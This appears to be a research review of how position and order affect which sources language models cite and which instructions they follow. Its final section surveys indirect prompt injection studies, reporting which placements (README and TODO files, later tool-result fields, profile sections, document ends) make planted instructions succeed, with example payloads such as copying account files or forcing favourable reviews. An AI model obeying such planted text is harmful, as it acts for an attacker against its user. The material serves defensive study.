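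Longer answers can't explain the whole difference between the studies. If a model cited the first page for 99% of claims and the second page for the rest, the second page would be cited in only about 5% of answers with five claims. In the replayed searches, the lower-ranked targets got at least one citation in about half the answers. Other features of the experiment, such as the matched texts or the models used, must therefore help explain why the models almost always cited the first page over the second.

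The distance a swap moves each page also differs between experiments. With two sources, a swap moves a page from one end of the list to the other. In the replayed searches, which had a median of about 12 pages per question in lists of five, the average swap moved each page about two places. Swapping neighbouring pages changed the target's citation rate by −3.3 points, swapping pages two or three places apart changed it by about 13 points, and swapping pages four places apart changed it by 30 points.

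The pattern suggests that distance matters, but the last figure comes from only ten pairs and has an interval from 0 to 60 points. In the other set of pairs, nine swaps across four places produced no difference.

The effect of rank also depends on the model. Chen and Koudas gave models from two companies the same questions and the same real sources in the same orders. Their intervals are narrow enough to rule out chance as the cause of the difference between GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. An older Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, strongly preferred the first of two matched pages, so not all Google models are indifferent to order on every task. Results for GPT-5.4 nano also may not hold for the larger GPT-5.4. Testing the same models on matched pairs, real pairs and longer lists, and recording every citation in order, would separate the effect of the model from that of the task.

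### The observed gap and the swap effect

In the original searches by the GPT-5.4 agent, the share of pages that got at least one citation fell steadily with rank:

| Rank in the search results | Pages with at least one citation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 85.1% |
| 2 | 66.0% |
| 3 | 54.0% |
| 4 | 49.8% |
| 5 | 42.8% |

The gap between the first and fifth places is 42.3 points, and the swap effect is 7.9. Selvam and Ghosh warn against treating these figures as parts of one total, for example by subtracting one from the other and attributing the remaining 34.4 points to the quality of the pages.

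The gap includes every page that the searches returned, while the swaps include only pairs of pages that supported the same fact. Order may matter more when two pages are equally useful than when only one of them answers the question. If so, the swap effect overstates how much position matters across all the searches.

The average swap also covered only about half the distance of the 42-point gap, which is between places four apart. If the effect grew evenly with distance, 7.9 points would become about 16 over four places, leaving 26 points of the gap for everything else. Using the 30 points from the ten longest swaps instead would leave 12, and using the zero from the nine longest swaps in the other set would leave all 42.

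The rewritten targets in the main experiment were also shorter, averaging about 580 words, compared with about 1,200 for the originals. The replay kept the agent's searches fixed, whereas in a live session the first result might influence what the agent searches for next. That could affect the citations in the logs but not in the replay.

So the swaps show that the logs are a poor measure of the effect of position, but not how much of the gap is due to position.

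### Being present and being first

In *Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law*, Cengiz (2026) concludes that moving the right article of law from fifth place to first doesn't change how often a model names it. The study used 300 questions from the entrance exams for Polish legal traineeships and 82,508 articles of law. For each question, a search system passed up to ten articles to Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which had to choose an answer and name the article that justified it.

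Cengiz did not move any article while keeping the others fixed. The conclusion comes from comparing search systems, two of which show the pattern especially well:

| | System with re-ranking | System without re-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Right article in first place | 72.3% | 51.9% |
| Right article in the first ten | 83.7% | 82.2% |
| Model names the right article | 67.3% | 70.3% |

The first two rows cover the 264 questions whose article was in the collection, and the last covers all 300. The model named the right article 3.0 points less often with the system that put it first much more often, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.19).

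This is weak evidence against a position effect, because the test could have missed a fairly large one. The re-ranking system put the right article first for 54 more questions than the other system did. If first place had made the model 10 percentage points more likely to name the article, it would have produced only about five more correct citations in 300 questions, a gain of 1.8 points. The results for the two systems differed on 37 questions, so the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 2 points. The systems also supplied different sets of other articles, which could have helped or hindered the model.

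The evidence that including the right article matters is much stronger. Without any documents, the model named the right article for 47.0% of questions, evidently from memory. When Cengiz put the right article into the context, the model named it for 70.3%. When the context instead contained other articles chosen at random from the right law, the model did worse than with no documents, at 37.7%. A search that finds the right law but misses the right article can therefore be worse than no search, and reordering its results would not fix this.

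### What the search decides first

Chen and Koudas also measured the influence of the search step in a working answer engine. Over 90 days they had collected answers to 651 questions about home internet. They then asked the same models the same questions 13 more times on 11 days, through an interface that showed the searches OpenAI's engine ran and the pages those searches returned.

All 22,315 pages the engine cited came from its own searches. It consulted an average of 26 pages per question and cited three. It cited 43.8% of the pages it ranked first, 12.2% of those ranked sixth to tenth, and 3.5% of those ranked 11th to 20th.

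The falling rates again combine the effects of position and quality. In the experiment with eight sources, the engine's original ranking still predicted which sources the models cited after the researchers changed the order, so the ranking reflects something about the pages themselves. GPT-5.4 nano's tendency to favor early sources could explain some of the fall, but the 17.6 points can't simply be subtracted here either, because the live lists were longer and included whole pages.

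The researchers then compared pages from the same website, to avoid crediting a page for its site's popularity. How often the searches returned a page and how often they placed it in the top five explained 32% of the variation in citations (interval 24 to 42%). Features of the page, such as its length, its headings and how well it matched the questions, explained 2.8%. Because the 32% includes a measure of rank, it can't be attributed purely to getting into the context.

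Appearing in search results more often can increase a page's citations more than ranking higher does. Suppose a page appears in the results for 10% of questions, always in last place, and the model cites it 43% of the time it appears, as GPT-5.4 nano did in the experiment. The page is then cited in 4.3% of answers. Moving it to first place, where the model would cite it 60% of the time, raises that to 6.0%. Leaving it in last place but getting it into the results for 20% of questions raises it to 8.6%.

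Publishers can't easily tell which searches their pages must match. OpenAI's engine split each question into about four queries and rewrote them on every run. In two runs on the same day, the queries overlapped by only 2.7% and the cited pages by 15%. Google rankings were also a poor guide, since 97% of the pages OpenAI's engine retrieved were missing from Google's first 50 results for the same queries.

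The model's memory also affects what it searches for. OpenAI's model included a brand in its queries in 67% of cases if it would have recommended that brand without searching, compared with 11% for other brands. It can also mention a brand from memory, which a source's position in the context can't explain. In 46% of its mentions of brands the user had not named, the brand did not appear in any of the cited pages.

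### Moving a page up or rewriting it

Publishers who want more citations can try to improve a page's rank or change its text. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *C-SEO Bench*, using more than 1,900 queries that covered product recommendations and general questions. They either moved a document within the context or changed its text, for example by adding statistics, simplifying the language or putting a summary at the top. They then measured how much earlier the model cited the document in its answer.

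The table shows how many places a document gains in the citation order, on average, from being moved to the top of the context and from the most successful change to its text.

| Type of query | GPT-4o mini: moved to first | GPT-4o mini: best text change | Claude 3.5 Haiku: moved to first | Claude 3.5 Haiku: best text change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail products | 2.77 | 0.36 | 1.61 | −0.29 |
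| Video games | 1.89 | 0.24 | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| Books | 1.60 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| Web questions | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| News | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Debates | 1.54 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.18 |

Moving the document to first place helped significantly in every case tested with both GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Changing the text produced a significant gain for GPT-4o mini in only three of the 54 combinations of method and query type that the researchers tested, all in recommendations of retail products or video games. No text change helped Claude 3.5 Haiku significantly.

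The comparison favours position in one respect, because the researchers could put a document wherever they liked, while a publisher has to get a search system to rank it higher. A randomly chosen document among ten starts, on average, between fifth and sixth place, so moving it to first is a jump of about 4.5 places, whereas a publisher might gain only one or two.

The outcome also differs from whether a page gets cited at all. A model that discusses products in the order it read about them would cite the first document first, even if it cited every document and recommended no product more strongly than the others. Both models date from 2024, and the later results from GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite show that newer models may or may not favour early sources.

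Changing a page's text can still affect how many citations it receives. Selvam and Ghosh found that a page formatted with headings and lists received 0.50 more citation markers per answer than a prose version with the same facts (interval 0.20 to 0.84). The effect on whether the page was cited at all was unclear (4.5 points, interval −1.4 to 10.4). Vishwakarma and colleagues found that formatting had little effect on which page was linked first. The two results are compatible, because extra markers for a page don't change which page comes first.

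Most of these tests change a document after the search has found it, so they would miss any change that makes the document less likely to be retrieved. Martinez describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues that included the search step, using 171,003 documents. Rewriting the main text to attract citations lowered the documents' presence in the first 20 results by about 9% and their final citations by 6%. A rewrite meant to appeal to the model can therefore reduce a page's citations by making it harder for the search system to find.

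## How the order of instructions affects which are followed

A model is normally supposed to follow every legitimate instruction it receives, whereas it may cite only some of the pages in a search result. Given a developer's style guide with twenty rules, a perfect model would follow all of them, whatever their order. Order can affect which rules a model follows when it misses some of them or when two of them conflict.

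### Lists of compatible instructions

In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to write marketing emails, product reviews and similar texts. Each prompt listed between 1 and 20 requirements, such as keeping sentences short or avoiding certain words. They drew these from a pool of 21 and shuffled them, so that each requirement appeared in many positions across 4,000 prompts.

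Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 8B and DeepSeek-R1 8B followed requirements near the start of the list more often than those near the end. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mixtral 8x7B followed the later ones more often.

The advantage of early requirements is hard to interpret because each position's score averages over all lists long enough to include it. The first position's score covers lists of every length, while the twentieth position's score covers only lists of 20. Nearly all the models complied less when a list had more than 15 requirements. A model might follow 95% of requirements in lists of up to 15 and 85% in longer lists, regardless of their order. With equal numbers of lists of each length, it would score 92.5% at the first position and 85% at the twentieth.

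This bias works against late requirements, so the preference for them in Claude, Gemini and Mixtral is better supported. Claude's and Gemini's compliance also spiked at the nineteenth position and dropped abruptly at the twentieth. If the prompts were spread evenly over list lengths, only about 200 had a twentieth requirement, so chance may explain some of that drop.

In shorter lists, order seems to make little difference. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) found no consistent relationship between position and compliance in lists of up to ten instructions. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 1 to 12 constraints in random order. The constraints were hard to satisfy together, such as avoiding a certain letter while writing an exact number of paragraphs, and even GPT-5.5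 satisfied all of them less than half the time once there were seven. But the correlation between a constraint's position and its pass rate averaged 0.029, so position explained less than 0.1% of the variation. A correlation detects a steady rise or fall, so it could miss a dip in the middle.

### Hundreds of instructions

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, tested much longer lists. Their benchmark, IFScale, asks a model to write a business report that includes between 10 and 500 given words, each listed as a separate instruction. They ran 20 models five times at each length and calculated

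primacy ratio = error rate in the last third of the list ÷ error rate in the first third

A ratio above 1 means the model missed late instructions more often than early ones. The ratio was low for short lists, peaked at about 150 to 200 instructions, and mostly fell to between 1.0 and 1.5 for lists of more than 300. Jaroslawicz and colleagues conclude that models follow early instructions more reliably when the list starts to exceed what they can handle, and fail more evenly across the list when it far exceeds that.

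The ratio is unreliable when errors are rare. With 100 instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro made about eight errors across five runs, and its ratio of 0.17 could come from one error in the last third and six in the first. When errors are very common, the ratio can't be high. Claude 3.5 Haiku included only 8.5% of the words in lists of 500, so its ratio would have been 1.34 even if all of those words had come from the first third.

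The gap between the two error rates shows a different pattern. The table gives estimates of this gap, calculated from the published accuracies and ratios by assuming that the error rate in the middle third was halfway between the rates in the first and last thirds.

| Model | Ratio, 250 instructions | Ratio, 500 instructions | Gap, 250 instructions | Gap, 500 instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1.48 | 1.17 | 32 points | 14 points |
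| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.89 | 1.62 | 54 points | 34 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.67 | 1.29 | 13 points | 13 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.77 | 1.39 | 15 points | 15 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.67 | 1.78 | 8 points | 17 points |
| o3 (high effort) | 2.33 | 1.69 | 2 points | 19 points |

The gap shrinks in Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4.1 mini, which missed most of the words in the longest lists. It grows in Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, the strongest of the six models. An early place in the list therefore made more difference in those two models at 500 instructions than at 250, although o3's ratio fell.

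The peak at 150 to 200 is out of date for newer models. The software company Arize reran the test in May 2026 and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. The new models made no errors on lists of 500 words, so order could make no difference at that length. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to miss words at about 750, while GPT-5.5 stayed at 99% up to 5,000, apart from one dip. If models favour early instructions only when they begin to make errors, the effect should now appear in these longer lists, but Arize did not compare errors by position.

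### Separating place from list length

A longer list has more instructions to follow, and more of them are far from the start. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) separated these two effects using rules that each replace one word with another, such as "lake" with "stone". The model had to rewrite a meaningless string of words by applying between 1 and 256 rules, listed in random order. A program checked each of the 642,430 words that needed replacing. Kutomanov tested only GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

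The model followed the first eight rules in the list almost equally well. After that, the drop in success relative to the first rule grew by a factor of about 1.7 each time a rule's number in the list doubled. For rules 65 to 128, the drop was 1.05 logits (a unit of log-odds), enough to lower a success rate of 95% to about 87%. Success did not recover at the end of the list, even though the last rules were closest to the text the model had to rewrite.

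The length of the list mattered more than a rule's position. Having 65 to 128 rules instead of one lowered success on each rule by about 2.8 logits, regardless of its position. For GPT-4o mini, removing unnecessary rules from a long list would therefore help more than moving an important rule to the top.

The small effect of the first eight places also fits Vasileva's finding of no order effect in lists of up to 12 constraints, but the tasks are so different that the agreement may be a coincidence.

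### When instructions conflict

Instructions can conflict even when their author meant them to work together. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. With a ten-line system prompt instructing it to work through the situation and the task before answering, the model correctly chose to drive in all 20 trials. When the same method was part of an interview-coaching product's prompt of more than 60 lines, the model chose correctly in 0 of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

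Jo attributes this result to instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which pushed the model to answer before it had reasoned. In one reply, the model recommended walking and then correctly explained why the car had to be at the car wash. The method was in the middle of the long prompt, and the experiment did not test it in other positions, so it can't rule out a position effect.

In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested directly contradictory instructions, such as two instructions to name data fields in different styles. They tested 14 open models from the Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and gpt-oss families, most of them both with and without reasoning, for a total of 26 set-ups. They used a program to score almost 1.9 million replies.

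Replies followed the first instruction much more often when both instructions were in the same message. Among replies that followed one of the two, 72 to 95% followed the first when they shared a message, compared with 23 to 63% when the same instructions were in separate messages. Both instructions came from the user's side of the conversation, so a difference in role can't explain the change.

This may be because people often send a new message to correct an earlier one, while two lines in the same message are more likely to belong to one plan. The experiment did not test this explanation, but it does show that a result from a single prompt may not apply to a conversation.

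Even within one prompt, models don't always favor the first instruction. *ConInstruct* (2025) also put contradictory constraints in one prompt, and found that models were more likely to follow a constraint the later it appeared. The two studies used different kinds of instructions, and *ConInstruct* had GPT-4o judge the answers, so it is unclear why their results differ.

Laddha and colleagues searched the models' replies for phrases typical of pointing out the contradiction or hedging, and found them in at most 2.9% of replies. A developer might therefore not notice from the output that two instructions disagree.

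### Training models to rank their sources

If models tend to follow later messages over earlier ones, a user could override the developer's instructions just by writing after them. To prevent this, Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024 that system messages outrank user messages and user messages outrank tool outputs. The aim is for the model to follow the system message because of its role, even when a later message contradicts it.

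Roles are given to a model only as markers in the token sequence, so it has to learn in training that some markers carry more authority than others. According to Jo's summary of Wallace and colleagues' paper, models without this training treat all sources of instructions equally.

Laddha and colleagues cite later work that teaches the ranking through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training makes the kinds that score well more likely. Developers can use prompts with conflicting instructions and give higher scores to answers that follow the higher-ranked source. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to rank system messages above developer messages, and developer messages above user messages.

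A language model may represent a text as a system message partly because the text comes early in the context. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state, to measure how strongly the model represented each token as part of a system message. This signal weakened quickly with distance from the start of the context, even when the system message was in its usual place. Position affected the signal more than the role markers did.

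### Tests that separate role from order

In the experiments by Laddha and colleagues, putting an instruction in the system message did not protect it from later conflicting ones in the Qwen models. The table shows how often models followed the first of two conflicting instructions with reasoning turned off. In the last column, the first instruction was the developer's policy in the system message, and a user message, tool result or saved note later contradicted it.

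| Model | Same message | Separate messages | Policy in the system message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86% | 48% | 9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 85% | 26% | 6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88% | 30% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89% | 54% | 42% |

Reasoning raised the policy's share from 6 to 17% in Qwen3-14B but lowered it from 42 to 35% in Qwen3.5-27B. In the two gpt-oss models, the developer's policy won most of the conflicts in which the model followed either instruction. When neither instruction came from the developer, order had little effect in these models, and the first of two messages won about 53% of the time. Successful training on roles would produce this pattern, but the gpt-oss and Qwen models differ in many other ways.

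To isolate the effect of role, the researchers sent the same policy either in the system message (the developer message for gpt-oss) or in a user message that labelled it as the operator's policy. The policy came first in both cases. When the task was to choose a tool or write a file, the model followed the policy over conflicting instructions less often when it was in the system message than when it was in the labelled user message, by 6 to 49 points across all 26 set-ups.

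Other studies also find that the wording of an instruction can matter more than its official role. *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) reports that models often ignore the priority of system messages but strongly follow cues of authority or consensus. Laddha and colleagues cite an experiment by Geng and colleagues in which phrases such as "CEO requires" in a user message influenced models more than the system role did.

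Stating the priorities explicitly helps only partly. When Laddha and colleagues numbered the instructions and told models that the lowest number should win, Qwen3.5-9B followed this rule 73% of the time without reasoning and 91% with it. None of the models could follow even two levels of priority in at least 95% of replies. The study didn't include closed models such as Claude or Gemini, whose training may differ.

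Role can also affect compliance when nothing conflicts. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, put the same block of rules either in the system message or at the start of the user's message, before a request for an essay. The rules came before the task in both cases, so this changed their role but barely changed their position. With 160 rules, moving them to the user's message had these effects on the share of rules followed:

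| Model | Change in compliance |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +6.6 points |
| Qwen 35B | +5.1 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | No significant difference |
| Qwen 27B | −1.8 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −8.7 points |

The smaller differences are less certain than the margins of error suggest. Each result compares two sets of 80 essays, but Eliav calculated the margins from thousands of individual rule checks. A poor essay can break many rules at once, so these checks aren't independent and the true margins are wider. Some of Gemini's failures also occurred because its responses contained leaked reasoning and no essay. Even so, a developer can't assume the system message is always the best place for rules.

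### Long conversations

As a conversation continues, an instruction in the first message gets farther from the current answer. At the same time, the total context gets longer, and more material comes between the instruction and the answer. That material may include new instructions as well as the model's own replies.

Kutomanov summarizes several studies that measured how well models follow instructions over multiple turns. In MMMT-IF (2024), by Epstein and colleagues, models answered questions about images over 20 turns while the user added requirements about the form of the answers. The share of requirements that three models met fell from 81% at the first turn to 64% at the last. In Multi-IF, which adds one requirement at the second turn and another at the third, the score of OpenAI's o1-preview fell from 87.7% to 70.7%.

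These declines reflect both the model losing track of early instructions and the growing number of instructions. In MMMT-IF, Claude 3.5 Sonnet met 100% of requirements when there was one and 74% when there were six. A model could therefore get worse over the conversation just because it had more instructions to follow, even if it never lost track of an early one.

SEQUOR, another test that Kutomanov describes, avoids this problem by including conversations with a single constraint that stays the same for 50 turns. Accuracy still fell by more than 11% between the first turn and the last, and by more than 38% when there were several constraints. A language model judged the answers, and it rejected 11.5% of the correct ones. A constant error rate would not create a decline, but the judge may have made more mistakes as the conversations grew longer.

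Context length alone doesn't explain the loss. When SEQUOR replaced a constraint halfway through a conversation, accuracy on the new one returned to its starting level, even though the context was already long. It then declined faster than before. In MMMT-IF, repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised compliance by 22.3 points on average, although it made the context slightly longer.

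The repetition also gathered scattered requirements into one place, so distance may not have been the cause. The model may have had trouble finding all the requirements that applied, or later messages may have made it less likely to follow earlier ones. Laddha and colleagues found that when messages conflict, a later one can override an earlier one even in a short conversation.

Compliance can also fade within a single answer. In Kutomanov's experiment, GPT-4o mini applied the rules less reliably as its answer went on. After an initial stretch with little loss, each doubling of the position in the answer lowered success by about 2.7 logits, enough to reduce a 99% success rate to about 87%. Kutomanov suggests that the growing distance from the rules may be the cause. But the model's own output grew at the same rate, and any mistakes in it could have made later ones more likely.

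An experiment could separate these causes by moving a block of neutral conversation from before the instruction to after it, which keeps the total length fixed. If compliance fell, total length could not be the cause. Replacing the neutral block with an equally long one full of other requests would then show how much the content matters at the same distance.

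## Where planted instructions do most harm

A model can also read instructions from people who have no right to instruct it. Suppose a user asks an assistant when a museum opens, and the museum's web page includes an instruction for AI systems to name the building's architect too. If the answer names the architect, the model has followed that instruction as well as the user's. The instruction on the page is an indirect prompt injection, which is an instruction that someone plants in material a model reads while working for someone else. A false passage differs because it misleads the model without telling it to do anything.

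A request to name an architect is harmless, but an agent that can send email or change files might carry out a dangerous request in the same way. Attackers often control only one review, comment or shared file, so defenders need to know whether some places are riskier than others. The risk could depend on where the instruction appears within a document or tool result, what kind of content contains it, or at which step the agent reads it.

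### Unread, ignored and refused

Planted text has no effect unless the agent reads it, so its chance of success is a product:

P(success) = P(read) × P(followed, if read)

Guo and colleagues mostly report the second factor, the attack success rate among runs in which the agent read the planted text. They identify those runs by searching what the agent retrieved for the exact planted words.

A defender needs to know both how often a model opens a file and how often it obeys instructions in that file. In the coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the project's README and TODO files in under 5% of its runs, compared with 77 to 88% for code and data files. Even if it obeyed everything it read in a README, an instruction planted there would succeed less than 5% of the time. The same instruction would become much more dangerous if a user told the agent to start with the documentation.

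An agent that doesn't carry out a planted instruction may have refused it or just ignored it. When attacks failed in the tool-use tasks, GPT-4o had ignored the instruction in 81.3% of cases, explicitly refused it in 0.7%, and tried but failed to comply in 18.0%. GPT-5.4 ignored the instruction in 66.8% of failed attacks and refused it in 33.2%.

A refusal shows that the agent recognized the instruction as illegitimate, and it can alert the user to the attack. When the agent ignores the instruction without comment, the reason is harder to determine. It may have judged the text suspicious, or the request may have been irrelevant to its current task. If the request was merely irrelevant, the agent might obey it where it fits the task better.

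Researchers can disagree about whether a model rejected an instruction or ignored it. In one of Rashidi's trials, Claude Haiku 4.5 read an instruction to change a permission, left the permission alone and reported that its audit was complete. Rashidi gives this as an example of principled rejection, but the reply never mentioned the instruction, so it would count as ignored under Guo and colleagues' definitions.

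### The start, middle and end of a document

Li, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Instruction-Following Robustness of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection*, ran an early test of the effect of position, using harmless instructions. They gave eight models a user's question and a search result with a second question inserted in it. The system prompt told the models to ignore any instructions in the search result. The researchers measured how far accuracy on the user's question fell.

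The inserted question hurt performance most when it came at the end of the search result. In the less robust models, performance fell further as the question moved from the start to the middle to the end. GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2 and Vicuna 33B were less sensitive to position, but the end was still the worst position for them. The user's question came before the search result, so a question inserted at the end was the last thing the model read before answering.

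Guo and colleagues repeated the comparison with agents, using the same planted wording in every position. The tool-use tasks involve activities such as bank transfers, travel and messaging, and each coding task combines several programming jobs. In the workflow tasks, the agent works across GitHub (code hosting), Slack (team chat), Confluence (a wiki) and Jira (an issue tracker). The table shows the success rate when the agent read the instruction.

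| Tasks and model | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, GPT-4o | 39.5% | 40.1% | 51.2% |
| Coding, GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 11.1% | 13.0% |
| Workflow, GPT-5.4 | 2.3% | 3.3% | 5.7% |

The end has the highest rate in every row, but only the tool-use result is clear. In coding, the rate at the end is 0.4 points higher than at the start. Guo and colleagues report margins of error of 1.4 to 1.9 points for similar coding tests, even with all three positions pooled, so this difference isn't evidence that position matters. The workflow design allows at most 200 runs per position, so 5.7% is at most about 11 successes and 2.3% at most about 5. The one large effect comes from GPT-4o, a model from 2024. GPT-5.4 followed planted instructions in only 0.3% of the tool-use runs, too few to show any effect of position.

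*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested instructions planted in long documents that a model reads in one go. The attacker tried to make the model approve a code change, put a link in an email summary, give a paper a score of 8 or 9 out of 9, or mark a job applicant as qualified. The table gives the attack's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B, with 100 synthetic documents per task, and how often the model did the same thing with nothing planted.

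| Task | Nothing planted | Front | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | 13% | 53% | 85% | 87% |
| Email summary | 0% | 62% | 71% | 70% |
| Paper review | 3% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Résumé screening | 7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With 100 documents, the margin of error can reach 9.6 points, so the email results are compatible with no position effect. The 34-point difference in code review is far too large to be due to chance. The résumé screening results can't show a position effect, because the attack always worked.

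Instructions planted in the middle worked about as well as those at the end in code review, but about as poorly as those at the start with GPT-4o. The only consistent result across the two experiments is that instructions at the start never worked better than those at the end. In *LongPIBench*, moving the instruction sometimes also changed the kind of text around it. In a résumé, for example, the three positions were the education section, the work experience and a footnote.

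The same tendency can appear within a single tool result. In *ToolHazard*, Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026) used tool results with several fields that an outsider could write in, such as comments and descriptions. Planted instructions succeeded more often in later fields. The agent receives all the fields together, so differences in what it opened are unlikely to explain this.

Guo and colleagues suggest that planted instructions succeed more often at the end of a tool result than in the middle because of recency. The end of the result is the last text in the context when the agent decides what to do next. But a line at the end of a document may also look like a separate note, while one in the middle interrupts the text around it. Adding neutral text after the planted instruction would help to separate these explanations. If the instruction succeeded less often as the added text grew longer,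 recency would be the more likely cause.

### Apparent authority

In Guo and colleagues' coding tasks, the kind of file an instruction was in made a bigger difference than its position. GPT-5.4 followed the same instruction 2.6 times as often when it was in a README or TODO file as when it was in a code or data file. The table breaks this down by what the instruction asked for.

| Surface | List every file | Add an unsafe database query | Copy the system's account file | Average of four other requests |
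|---|---|---|---|---|
| README | 86% | 79% | 17% | 0% |
| TODO | 61% | 59% | 0% | 1% |
| Code file | 19% | 11% | 2% | 3% |
| Data file | 30% | 28% | 5% | 2% |

Nearly all of the difference comes from the first two requests, listing a project's files and adding a function. These are ordinary chores that a developer would expect to find in a README or a TODO list. The agent never deleted the system's account file, wherever the request appeared. When asked to write a selection program that favoured some groups of applicants, it complied in 10% of cases if the text was in a code file and never if it was in the README.

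All four surfaces reach the model as tool results, so the authority that training gives to system and user messages can't explain the difference between them. The surfaces differ in how authoritative their text appears. People write README files to tell others how to work on a project, and an agent that disregarded them would often do its job badly, but there is no good reason for a table of temperatures to contain instructions.

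Order is a poor explanation for this pattern. Guo and colleagues also put the planted text at the end of the user's message and in a tool's description, both of which come before any file the agent opens. If closeness to the agent's next action explained the pattern, the text should have had little effect in these places. But GPT-5.4 carried out four of the seven requests at least 97% of the time in both.

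The coding experiment doesn't rule out some effect of order. Each task began by telling the agent to look over the project's files, including its documentation, so the agent may have tended to read the README early. In a separate test that varied the reading order for one workflow task, planted instructions still succeeded more often in Slack and GitHub than in Confluence and Jira. The differences were small, with success rates ranging from 6.9% for Slack to 1.4% for Jira, and the margins of error overlap slightly even for these two.

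Authority also doesn't fully explain how often a model follows planted instructions. In the tool-use tasks, GPT-4o followed instructions in web pages and reviews about 60% of the time and those in emails about 28% of the time, though a stranger's restaurant review hardly has more authority than an email. The agent may have treated the review as more relevant because it had opened the review to help make a choice.

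Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, found a similar pattern on a copy of LinkedIn, the professional networking site. The user wanted to know whether a job candidate could legally work in the EU. The researchers planted text that tried to make the agent click a button or link, and measured how often three open models did so:

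| Place of the planted text | User names no section | User says to check "About" |
|---|---|---|
| Random post in the feed | 4% | 1% |
| Candidate's post in the feed | 9% | 7% |
| Recommendation on the profile | 29% | 20% |
| "About" section of the profile | 52% | 59% |

Planted instructions worked least often in the feed, even though the task sent the agent through it to reach the profile. They worked most often in the section where the agent expected to find its answer, and directing the agent there raised their success rate slightly. The rates don't distinguish instructions the agent never read from those it read but didn't follow, so part of the difference could come from how closely the agent examined each part of the site.

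The most dangerous location for planted instructions also varies between models. In the tool-use tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro, unlike GPT-4o, was most susceptible to instructions in shared documents and calendar entries. GPT-5-mini and Grok 4.6, like GPT-5.4, were susceptible to instructions in README and TODO files. Guo and colleagues inferred these differences from the models' behaviour and did not look for their cause inside the models.

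### Early and late steps

Studies disagree about whether a planted instruction does more harm when an agent reads it early in a task. Rashidi reports that the harm falls steeply from the first tool call to the third, and Mou and colleagues also find that instructions do more harm when read earlier. Guo and colleagues find that timing has little effect.

| | Guo and colleagues | Mou and colleagues | Rashidi |
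|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | One workflow task, 24 reading orders | 87 tasks, about 16 steps each on average | 20 tasks, three tools each |
| What changed with the step | Reading order | The field that held the text | The tool that returned the text |
| Planted request | Same wording throughout | Written for each environment | Written for each task |
| Only runs that read the text | Yes | No | Reported separately |
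| Result | 6.8% when read first, 4.9% when read last | Higher when read earlier | 60%, 20% and 10% at calls 1, 2 and 3 |

Unread text explains most of the fall in Rashidi's results, because GPT-4o-mini often answered the user after one call. For example, when asked about the week's meetings, it looked at the calendar and replied without opening the contact list, where the instruction was. The equation shows how much this matters:

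| Tool call | Read | Followed, if read | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.10 |

If the agent had kept following 67% of the instructions it read, success at the second call would still have fallen to 23%. The drop in how often the agent read the instructions therefore accounts for about 37 of the 40 points lost between the first and second calls.

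The second factor falls too, but the agent read the text in only seven trials at the third call and obeyed it in two. A drop this large from the first call would occur by chance about 18% of the time. Across all the later calls, the agent obeyed in 6 of the 19 trials in which it read the text, a borderline result. In one of the two trials in which it obeyed at the third call, the agent had skipped ahead and used that tool first. Rashidi judged whether the agent had read the text from the number of calls it made, which is a rougher method than searching for the planted words.

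Rashidi suggests that an agent gets harder to divert once earlier results have made its task clear. Another possibility is that tasks that reach a third call differ from those that end after one. No task needed more than three tools, so the zeros at the fourth and fifth calls show very little. In the five trials where the agent made extra calls and reached the planted instruction, it did not obey it.

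Mou and colleagues used longer tasks and more capable models, so early stopping is less of a problem. They also used only places that an agent had read when it did the task without an attack. But choosing an earlier place meant choosing a different field, which might appear more authoritative or fit the request better. Their scores include runs in which the attacked agent never reached the text. An early instruction also leaves the agent more steps in which to carry it out.

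Guo and colleagues had the cleanest design. They rewrote the instructions for a single task so that GPT-5.4 read its four surfaces in all 24 possible orders, and they planted text in one surface at a time, for a total of 1,440 runs. Each surface appeared in each position equally often, so differences between surfaces could not be mistaken for an effect of order.

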